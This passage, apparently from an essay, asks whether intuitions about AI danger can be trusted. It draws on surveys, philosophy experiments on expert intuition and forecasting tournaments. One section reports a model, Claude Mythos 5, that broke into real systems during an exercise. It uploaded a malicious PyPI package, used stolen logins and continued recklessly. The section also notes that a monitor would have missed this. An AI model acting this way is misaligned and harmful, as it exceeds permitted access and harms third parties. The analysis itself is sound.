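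| Rating of future AI | After reading that it will stay unintelligent | After reading that it will surpass humans |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 |

The forecast of superhuman AI made AI seem both more dangerous and more trustworthy. In nine studies totaling 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett consistently found that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

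This might only mean that a clever machine would know more about morality, which is plausible. So in later studies they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They asked separately whether the AI would understand moral norms and whether it would be motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. People expected a smarter AI to have both more understanding and more motivation. The expectation about motivation conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, a common claim in AI safety that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal.

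Some philosophers reject that thesis, and Myers and Everett do not assume it. They accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this largely to the work developers put into training them. If so, people who infer morality from intelligence will often be right about today's chatbots and wrong about a system whose developers skipped that work.

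The expectation has limits, since even the participants who read the optimistic forecast thought that AI would be less moral than the average human. In a YouGov poll (2026), 64% of American adults had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

The results also bear on Machery's suggestion that people misjudge cases that separate properties that normally occur together. Myers and Everett show that people expect intelligence and morality to occur together in machines. They do not show that people learned this from other humans, and one finding fits poorly with that idea. In two of the studies, a sudden rise in intelligence improved people's view of an AI's morality more than their view of a man's.

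Their findings on danger are less consistent, which makes them more worrying for anyone who relies on intuition here. Two of the studies used almost the same story, in which a breakthrough suddenly makes an unintelligent AI superintelligent. In one, participants rated how dangerous the AI was before and after the breakthrough, and the ratings fell slightly, though the evidence for the fall was weak. In the other, participants said directly how much the breakthrough had changed the danger, and their answers showed a clear increase of 0.46 standard deviations.

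These were different groups of people, so the comparison is rough. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence affects perceived danger in two opposite ways, since a smarter machine could do more harm but also seems to mean well. A small change in the question might then change which effect is stronger. That would be a problem for both the intuition that superhuman machines are obviously dangerous and the rival intuition that they would surely care about us.

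### How bad extinction seems

How much people worry about AI should depend on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

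Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80% or 100% of people, and gave some participants altered versions. The table shows how many of the participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order agreed with Parfit that the second difference, between 80% and 100% dying, is greater.

| Version | Britain | United States |
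|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| Plain description with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most of these versions change the case itself, not just its description. Losing a long and happy future is worse than losing an ordinary one, so people who answered differently in the last version were responding to a relevant fact. The reminder is the best candidate for a framing effect. It was that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone, which readers could have worked out for themselves. Yet in both countries it doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit.

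In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) concluded that ordinary people's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable". This instability may not be a defect, because if people had forgotten about the future, the reminder helped them, much as the footbridge case may help readers of the sidetrack case notice the person on the other track. But a reminder about the victims' suffering might have pushed people the other way, and none of the versions included one, so it is hard to say whether the reminder about the future corrected an oversight or led people to give the future too much weight relative to the suffering.

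Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the plain outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit without any reminder. They may have thought harder about the question, or taken up the cause because extinction already seemed uniquely bad to them.

### Age, sex and education

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults, weighted the answers to represent the population, and estimated that 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. This belief may have become more common since then. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, though the question was different.

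The 2023 poll found these differences between groups:

- **Age:** older people thought extinction from AI less likely and were more doubtful that AI would ever be smarter than people. But the oldest group was also the most supportive of a pause in some AI research.
- **Sex:** women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but they expected more harm from it and were keener on a pause. Opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men.
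- **Education:** people with at most a high-school education were slightly more likely to say that they did not worry about AI at all.

Groups can't be ranked simply by how alarmed they are, since a person can doubt that AI will ever outthink humans and still want a pause, perhaps out of concern about jobs or misinformation. Support for a pause also depends on how much risk someone will accept for the benefits, so two people with the same estimate of the danger can reasonably disagree about whether to pause.

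Whether these differences reflect irrelevant factors depends on their causes. In another 2023 poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions. Young people presumably have no special knowledge of asteroids, so much of the gap over AI probably comes from a general attitude to extinction. In that case, age has little to do with evidence about AI and looks like an irrelevant factor.

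On questions about everyday life, by contrast, young adults were at first less worried than older ones. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the gap had almost closed, at 55% and 59%. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. A fixed difference in temperament cannot easily explain such a quick change. Young people were more plausibly responding to what they saw happening, in which case the age gap would reflect a difference in evidence.

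The difference between men's and women's judgments may partly reflect their different experience with AI. YouGov (2025) found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used AI to help with coding, and men used it more for many other purposes. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned that it could cause extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Comparing men and women with similar experience of AI could test this explanation. The education gap is smaller, and it concerns worry in daily life, which is not the same as belief. Rethink Priorities suggests that office workers may worry more because they expect AI to affect their own jobs.

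None of these comparisons can be conclusive, because researchers cannot randomly assign age, sex or schooling as they can the order in which people read things.

### The missing order experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomized the order of cases about AI danger and reported whether it matters. Several studies come close.

In April 2023, YouGov asked about concern over extinction from AI in two polls. In the first, the question followed one that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov dropped that lead-in and also asked about other causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. This is weak evidence that the surrounding questions had little effect on people's answers, since YouGov changed several things at once and did not assign people to the polls at random. Broad categories such as "somewhat concerned"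 could also hide large changes in people's estimates of the risk.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Participants randomly assigned to answer this question first gave a median of 20%. The rest first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. However, the city question made no significant difference to how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues, so the thresholds they gave may have had little connection with their priorities.

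In another of their experiments, some participants took a short course on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause, including AI, was 5% among people who took the course and 12% among those who did not. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the course was not meant to teach anyone how likely extinction is.

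Existing data might already contain an order effect in judgments about AI. In their third study, Hoes and Gilardi showed people statements about AI's risks and benefits in random order. Their article does not analyse the effect of the order, but the data are public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) could supply material for a new experiment. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat".

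A purpose-built experiment could use comparisons that already appear in the debate:

1. Everyone judges the same target case, in which a company builds an AI that outperforms people at every job. They estimate the chance that humans will lose control of it, and say whether this is more or less likely than several familiar events.
2. Before the target case, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants read about gorillas that accidentally created humans. Another quarter read about calculators, which beat everyone at sums and threaten nobody. The third quarter read an unrelated story of the same length, and the last read nothing.
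3. Everyone then reads whatever they have not yet seen, and judges the target case again.

The first judgments could differ for good reasons, because the gorilla story might draw attention to something relevant. By the second judgment everyone has read the same material, so any remaining difference comes from the order. Some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so half of each group should answer only at the end.

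The experiment would have to be large. If 40% of one group and 50% of another really think that loss of control is more likely than not, researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only a few dozen per group, they would risk repeating the Truetemp case, in which philosophers spent a decade debating an order effect that later disappeared.

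## Whether philosophers' training protects their intuitions

Even a very large experiment on ordinary people may reveal little about people who have studied a question for years. Philosophers raised this objection soon after the first experiments on their own cases, most of which used American undergraduates. It has become the most popular reply to the restrictionist challenge, and philosophers call it the expertise defense:

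1. Experiments show that irrelevant factors influence untrained people's intuitions about philosophical cases.
2. The intuitions that philosophers use as evidence are those of trained philosophers.
3. Training makes philosophers' intuitions much less open to irrelevant factors.
4. So the experiments give little reason to distrust the intuitions that philosophers use.

Steven Hales, Kirk Ludwig and Timothy Williamson defend versions of this argument, and all three compare philosophy with other disciplines. Physicists do not consult beginners' intuitions about physics, and mathematicians do not give up a theorem because it seems odd to undergraduates. Hales, whom Buckwalter quotes in *Intuition Fail*, thinks philosophers' intuitions are likewise much more reliable than other people's. Ludwig suggests this is because a philosopher's answer is more likely to come purely from understanding the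 concept, while an untrained person may respond to what a question seems to hint at.

The comparison has limits, since mathematicians can check a proof, while philosophers have disagreed about central questions since the subject began. Horvath also points out that philosophers' undisputed general expertise is not enough. They know more about theories of knowledge than other people do, but step 3 requires skill at judging imaginary cases.

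Williamson thinks that people trained in an established discipline deserve a presumption of competence. Critics already accept that a philosophical education improves people's arguments and their reading of texts, so they would need a reason to deny that it also improves their thought experiments. On this view, experimenters who have tested only students have not yet given philosophers a reason to change anything.

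Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, reply that step 3 contains two empirical claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better. Anyone who relies on these claims should have evidence for them.

Williamson is right that an effect found in undergraduates need not appear in professors. But presuming that philosophers are generally competent is weak support for the claim that they have a specific skill, which experimenters can measure. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it. Their confidence adds little support, because people generally notice other people's biases much more easily than their own.

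### How expertise develops

Long experience does not always make people good at a task. Meteorologists, livestock judges and chess players consistently outperform novices, while clinical psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters generally do not. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Experts in the successful fields see very many cases and soon learn whether they judged each one correctly. A philosophy student who judges that Smith lacks knowledge in a Gettier case learns only whether the teacher agrees.

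Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues consider and reject three advantages that philosophers might have. One is better concepts, such as a sharper concept of knowledge. But people need correction to improve their concepts, and philosophers "do not receive anything like the kind of substantial feedback" required.

Mastery of theories might also protect philosophers' intuitions. Knowing physics shapes what a physicist expects to happen, and holding a theory of knowledge might similarly shape how a case strikes a philosopher. This would help only if the theory were accurate, and philosophers lack the feedback to find out whether it is. Using an intuition to support the theory that produced it would also be circular.

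Finally, philosophers have a lot of practice with imaginary cases, so they might have learned to focus on the details that matter. They probably read texts closely and assess arguments well. But expertise tends to be narrow, so these skills may not carry over to judging cases.

Steve Clarke drew a stronger conclusion in 2013, that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate professional intuitions. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, makes three objections:

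- Much of the research on feedback concerns predictions, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to have a heart attack. Philosophers who analyse the concept of knowledge are not predicting anything.
- Many of the studies compare experts with simple statistical formulas. An expert can lose to a formula and still beat a novice, and no formula exists for deciding whether Smith has knowledge.
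- People become experts at some tasks without much direct feedback, and Bach thinks that these tasks are more like philosophical theorising.

These objections weaken the inference from poor feedback to poor intuitions, but they don't show that philosophers' intuitions are good. They also do little to support a philosopher's strong feeling about what superhuman machines will do, because that feeling *is* a prediction.

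### Do experts give different answers?

Expertise could protect intuitions in two ways, which Horvath calls mastery and immunity. Masters are far better judges than beginners overall, even if irrelevant factors sometimes mislead them. People with immunity may not be better judges overall, but irrelevant factors influence them less than they influence beginners.

Horvath uses chess as an example of mastery. A player rated 2400, about the level of an international master, should lose only about one game in 175 to a club player rated 1800. Yet chess masters are subject to order effects and can abandon the correct solution to a problem because of an unrelated one they saw earlier. Nobody would conclude from this that a beginner's advice is as good as a master's. Michael Devitt makes a similar point about philosophers, whose intuitions could be better than other people's in general even if irrelevant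 factors influence philosophers as much as anyone else.

Philosophers are hard to test for mastery because nobody has an independent way to check their answers. Horvath therefore looks for a minimum sign of it, a very large difference between experts' and laypeople's answers. In a study of the Gödel story, Edouard Machery found that 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of laypeople gave Kripke's answer, a difference that was not significant. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier compared philosophers and laypeople on six thought experiments and found significant differences in three, but the two groups' average answers mostly fell on the same side of the scale.

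Philosophers may judge well even when their answers are similar to laypeople's. Most laypeople already share philosophers' intuition about Gettier cases, so there is little for training to change. But if both groups judge well, that doesn't support the expertise defense, because laypeople judge well without the training.

Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found a clearer advantage in 2016, when they compared epistemologists, who specialise in the theory of knowledge, with laypeople. In one story a little girl believes that she knows how a coin will land. About 34% of the laypeople agreed that she knew, but only 4% of the epistemologists did. Horvath and Wiegmann then tested 178 more laypeople on six versions of the coin story, showing each person only one version so that no other case could influence their answer. Across the six versions, about 36% still agreed.

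The epistemologists' other answers were more awkward for the profession. According to textbooks, someone who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fakes does not know that it is a barn. Horvath and Wiegmann used similar cases with other objects, and on average both groups leaned towards saying the person *does* know, though the epistemologists were sharply divided. Either the textbook answer is right and many experts have the wrong intuition, or it is wrong and philosophers built a consensus on an intuition many of them do not share.

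### Order and framing effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers are immune to order effects, in which the order of cases changes people's judgments about them. They gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The cases included the footbridge and sidetrack problems, and pairs about moral luck, in which the same conduct does harm in one case and none in the other. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

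The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of pursuing one. This would explain why pushing someone off the footbridge seems worse than diverting the trolley. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read the sidetrack case first, but only 46% did if they had read the footbridge case first. The gap grew to 70% against 28% when the order of the moral-luck cases favoured the same answer. Even among people with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

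Ethicists often derive principles from judgments about cases. If the order in which they consider the cases affects their judgments, it will also affect their principles. Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophers' skill lies largely in finding principles to justify judgments they make for the same reasons as everyone else.

A larger experiment gives less support to this suspicion. In *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time 59% of the philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading the sidetrack case first, and 62% after reading the other case first. But the questionnaire had changed, and only 66 philosophers answered it under conditions close to the original ones, so the earlier result could still be real.

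The order effect on the cases themselves did replicate. Every participant read the sidetrack case and either the footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The table gives the percentage of philosophers who rated the two cases as equally good or bad.

| Philosophers | Sidetrack case first | Other case first |
|---|---|---|
| Professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
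| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |
| People reporting both expertise and a stable opinion | 35% | 49% |

The effect looks largest among professors of ethics, but this comparison included only 99 of them, so their difference from other philosophers may be due to chance. There is no sign that they were immune. This makes it harder to explain the order effect as the footbridge case helpfully drawing attention to the person on the sidetrack, since a specialist in ethics should not need a reminder that this person will die.

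The framing effect was even larger. Participants read a version of the disease problem or a similar one about a nuclear accident. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, and 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. If one option is better, the 47-point gap means that philosophers chose the worse one at least 23% of the time, on average across the two wordings. Among the few philosophers who claimed both expertise on this kind of framing and a stable opinion about it, 24 of 28 chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 8 of 19 did when they described lives saved.

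Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect on each case, including how they might respond if someone described it differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer to answer, but the order and framing effects did not shrink. Reading another version had more influence than imagining one. In a second problem with the opposite wording, the gap across all participants was only four points. Some may have repeated their first choice to be consistent, so the smaller gap doesn't show that their second answers were better.

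David Mandel suggested that the framing effect might be rational. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the certain option is more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have produced the same gap in the second problem. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact. They say they were surprised to find no level of expertise that reduced the effects.

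### A bias that did not replicate

A smaller study seemed to show that philosophers have a bias of their own. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story about a captain who is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to release the others if a visitor shoots one of them. Some participants read that they were the visitor, while others read that the visitor was a man called Jim. A second experiment varied the sidetrack case in the same way. The table gives the percentage who said that Jim or "you" must shoot in the first experiment, or may divert the trolley in the second.

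| Judgment | Philosophers: "you" | Philosophers: someone else | Undergraduates: "you" | Undergraduates: someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory to shoot one villager | 36% | 9% | 19% | 53% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley | 89% | 64% | 65% | 90% |

Philosophers were more likely to judge an act obligatory or permissible when they imagined doing it themselves, while undergraduates were more likely to do so when they imagined someone else doing it. Tobia and colleagues considered whether philosophers might have a good reason for this, such as believing that their own motives are better than Jim's. But this belief would help the expertise defense only if it were true, and other research has found that ethicists behave no better than other philosophers.

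The effect is probably not real, so it may not need explaining. The experiments involved only 62 and 49 philosophers, and a larger study found no such difference in philosophers or laypeople. Andow's experiments on laypeople had not detected an effect of this change either. Another early study found that the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, but similar priming effects have failed to replicate. Critics of the expertise defense therefore have less evidence than the number of published studies suggests.

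The larger study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. The question mentioned either saving the five or killing the fisherman, and this difference significantly affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. In the disease problem, however, the wording did influence the philosophers.

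Over all five cases, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. The philosophers' advantage in the shark case is also uncertain. In the discussion below their article, the researchers acknowledged that this result would not be significant if they corrected for testing several cases, although they still expected it to replicate.

Other experiments have found no general pattern of protection. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave people the footbridge case with either the usual two options or those two plus four in between. The extra options significantly changed ethicists' judgments about the original two, but not laypeople's. Guido Löhr asked philosophers about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. The philosophers were somewhat more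 consistent than laypeople, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers. Eric Schulz and colleagues found that warmth, an aspect of extraversion, predicted whether people thought free will was possible in a deterministic world, even among experts on the subject.

### Skills that might protect some intuitions

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, accept that philosophers' intuitions are not generally immune to bias. They look for expertise in what philosophers do with intuitions, and argue that no single skill could protect all intuitions, because the sources of error differ. Emotion may explain the order effect in trolley cases, while in judgments about knowledge, people often mistakenly assume that others have the same information they do. Learning to correct for one of these influences may not protect against the other.

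Some philosophers use thought experiments to support a verdict, as Gettier did, while others use them to bring out conflicting intuitions, such as those about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank. Tamar Gendler examined imaginary cases about personal identity and concluded that many are too far from ordinary life to produce useful intuitions. A philosopher who examines a case this way may notice a bias that misleads people who accept the first answer that comes to mind.

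Egler and Ross argue that one technique already has experimental support: ordinary language analysis, in which philosophers compare a word's everyday meaning with its use in an argument. They cite evidence that the technique protects philosophers who use it from a particular kind of bias in one line of inquiry. It relies on abilities most people have, but Egler and Ross assume that people normally need philosophical training to use it well on philosophical problems. Their example supports a method of checking intuitions but gives no reason to trust an expert's unchecked reaction.

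The same limit applies to skill at eliciting intuitions. De Cruz, in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, describes philosophers as experts at this. People who are good at designing cases can bring out false intuitions very clearly, as well as true ones.

In *Forming Impressions*, Chudnoff defends the intuitions themselves. He argues that much of philosophy consists of deliberate work to improve them by drawing distinctions, clarifying meanings and suggesting analogies until a case looks different. Unlike survey participants, someone who reaches the Gödel story in Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* has already read a whole lecture of preparation. So even if an irrelevant factor influences the reader's intuition, a survey does not show how strong that influence is after that preparation.

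A reader of Chudnoff's blog post objected that if philosophers start with bad intuitions and have no independent check on the results, this work may only make their errors more coherent. Chudnoff answers that people can know in general that drawing distinctions helps, without proving it for each case. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much drawing distinctions helps. Philosophers of language have presumably had much of the preparation Chudnoff describes, yet in Machery's study they gave Kripke's answer only slightly more often than laypeople did. Ethicists have spent years on the distinctions relevant to trolley problems, but the order in which they see the cases still influences their judgments.

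Training could even create an order effect. Michael Otsuka has suggested that most moral philosophers accept diverting the trolley onto a loop because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced that case alongside the sidetrack problem. When Otsuka presented undergraduates with the footbridge case and then a looping case, most of those who gave an opinion thought diverting the trolley was wrong. This was only a show of hands. Schwitzgebel also says a preliminary look at published papers found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. But if Otsuka is right, many moral philosophers could share an intuition because they learned the cases in the same order.

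Horvath concludes that the intuitive expertise the defense needs is "largely a myth". He counts philosophers as immune only if irrelevant factors affect them substantially less than they affect laypeople across a wide range of cases, and nobody has shown this. The evidence against general immunity is strong in ethics, where order and framing influence specialists in the best experiments. It is weaker elsewhere, and the coin story suggests that training in epistemology can correct some mistakes. But Horvath and Wiegmann point out that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which of their intuitions training has protected, so anyone who claims this protection for a particular intuition needs an experiment on cases of that kind.

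## Whether people who study AI have reliable intuitions about its danger

Philosophers seldom find out whether their judgments about imaginary cases are right, but people who study AI make predictions and learn within months whether some of them were correct. Their sense of danger might therefore be a trained skill, like a firefighter's sense that a building is about to collapse. It might also be like a stock trader's hunch, which can feel just as certain but deserves much less trust.

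### When trained intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein studied the successful snap judgments of professionals such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition went wrong. When they tried to work out where they differed, they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, even if the expert cannot name it. For example, some nurses could detect infections in newborns before the blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers who went through particular cases with them found that the nurses were responding to real signs, some not yet in the medical literature.

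An intuition of this kind deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular, meaning that there are stable relationships between signs people can observe and what happens next.
- The person has had long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but they can learn to recognise good bets because those bets pay off in the long run. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is close to hopeless by comparison. They rely on a study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than newspaper readers.

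Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he felt their tongues to check. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because it often depends on how well a person's information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together very well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. They can't both be close to the truth, and their certainty doesn't help an outsider choose between them.

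Professionals are often skilled at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Someone who gets plenty of feedback on short-term tasks can easily carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones.

### Which questions about AI get feedback

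"AI is dangerous" combines several predictions, and they do very differently on the two conditions.

| Question | Regular environment? | Practice with quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| How will AI score on a known benchmark next year? | Fairly regular, since scores often follow trends | Yes |
| Will a model misbehave in a test? | Partly, since new models may behave differently | Some, but results can be ambiguous |
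| Will AI take control from humans? | Unknown | No |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | Unknown | No |

Takeover might be more predictable than politics if it follows from how companies build and train AI. But nobody has seen an AI takeover, let alone enough of them to learn the warning signs, so an intuition about it fails the practice condition even if the environment is perfectly regular. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) similarly describes existential risk as having "slow accuracy feedback" and few good early indicators.

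The research organisation Epoch AI helped to score forecasts that 421 people had made about AI developments in 2025. Nearly three quarters of the forecasters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. About three quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
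|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

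The forecast for FrontierMath was impressive because the best score was only 2% when the survey opened, though it jumped to 24% soon afterwards. Forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

People who follow AI closely seem to have fractionated expertise, meaning that they are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. They can predict benchmark scores a year ahead but are much less accurate about revenue or public opinion, let alone AI's effects on civilisation. Some explained that they had extrapolated trends, so their success was not due to intuition alone. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the accuracy of their one-year forecasts did little to show whose longer-term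 view was right.

### What one incident tested

Whether models misbehave bears more directly on whether they are dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had broken into real computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

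To see what this incident can teach anyone about AI danger, it helps to split the danger claim into parts:

1. AI systems become capable of doing great harm.
2. They sometimes do harm that their developers do not want.
3. They seek power or resist human control in many different situations.
4. People fail to notice or stop them.
5. Humans lose control for good, or die out.

The incident is mainly evidence about part 2. Anyone who expected a capable model to harm outsiders for the sake of a narrow task was right in this case. The incident does little to support part 3, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other AI systems and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

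The evidence on part 4 is mixed. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. Other safeguards would have caught it, but Anthropic had switched off the usual ones for the exercise.

Even here, the feedback was slow and unclear. Anthropic later found a similar incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It also revised its explanation of the Mythos 5 incident. In July, Anthropic thought the model had attacked real targets because the model believed they were simulated, as it kept stating. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic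 concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The drop suggests progress, but the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Researchers who look at such results every week may well develop an intuition for when a model will cut corners, but they get no comparable practice at judging whether cutting corners leads to takeover.

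### The 2022 tournament

Researchers have no record of past AI takeovers to learn from, but they can at least check whether well-informed people agree. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in tournaments on short-range questions about world events, and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They all made, explained and debated forecasts, and could earn money by persuading others.

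The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The differences within each group were far larger than this eightfold gap. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates ranging from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Everyone answered in percentages, so the format effects found in the institute's survey of college graduates may have influenced these numbers too, but they cannot explain why people who answered the same question disagreed so much.

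The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. If the AI estimates were based mainly on knowledge of AI, they should have little to do with a person's views on nuclear war. The correlation could be reasonable, since AI might make the other threats worse, or someone might think that governments handle all of them badly. But it also fits the simpler explanation that people differ in how easily they can believe in catastrophe.

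Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that if participants were carefully weighing evidence, it is puzzling that their forecasts did not converge. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to receive an embarrassing score. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much AI risk others would predict.

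The first finding is weaker support than it looks. If AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans, a believer *should* make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because the question had a right answer and the believers missed it. They may have spent too much time with people who agreed with them, which may also explain why Epoch AI's worried forecasters expected more public concern than there was.

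Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One thought written comments were a poor way to argue about such a complicated subject, and another had often waited more than a week for a reply. Teams may also have become stubborn. Richer discussion would have been a better test, and the institute tried it the following year.

### What the scores leave out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

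Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
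| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

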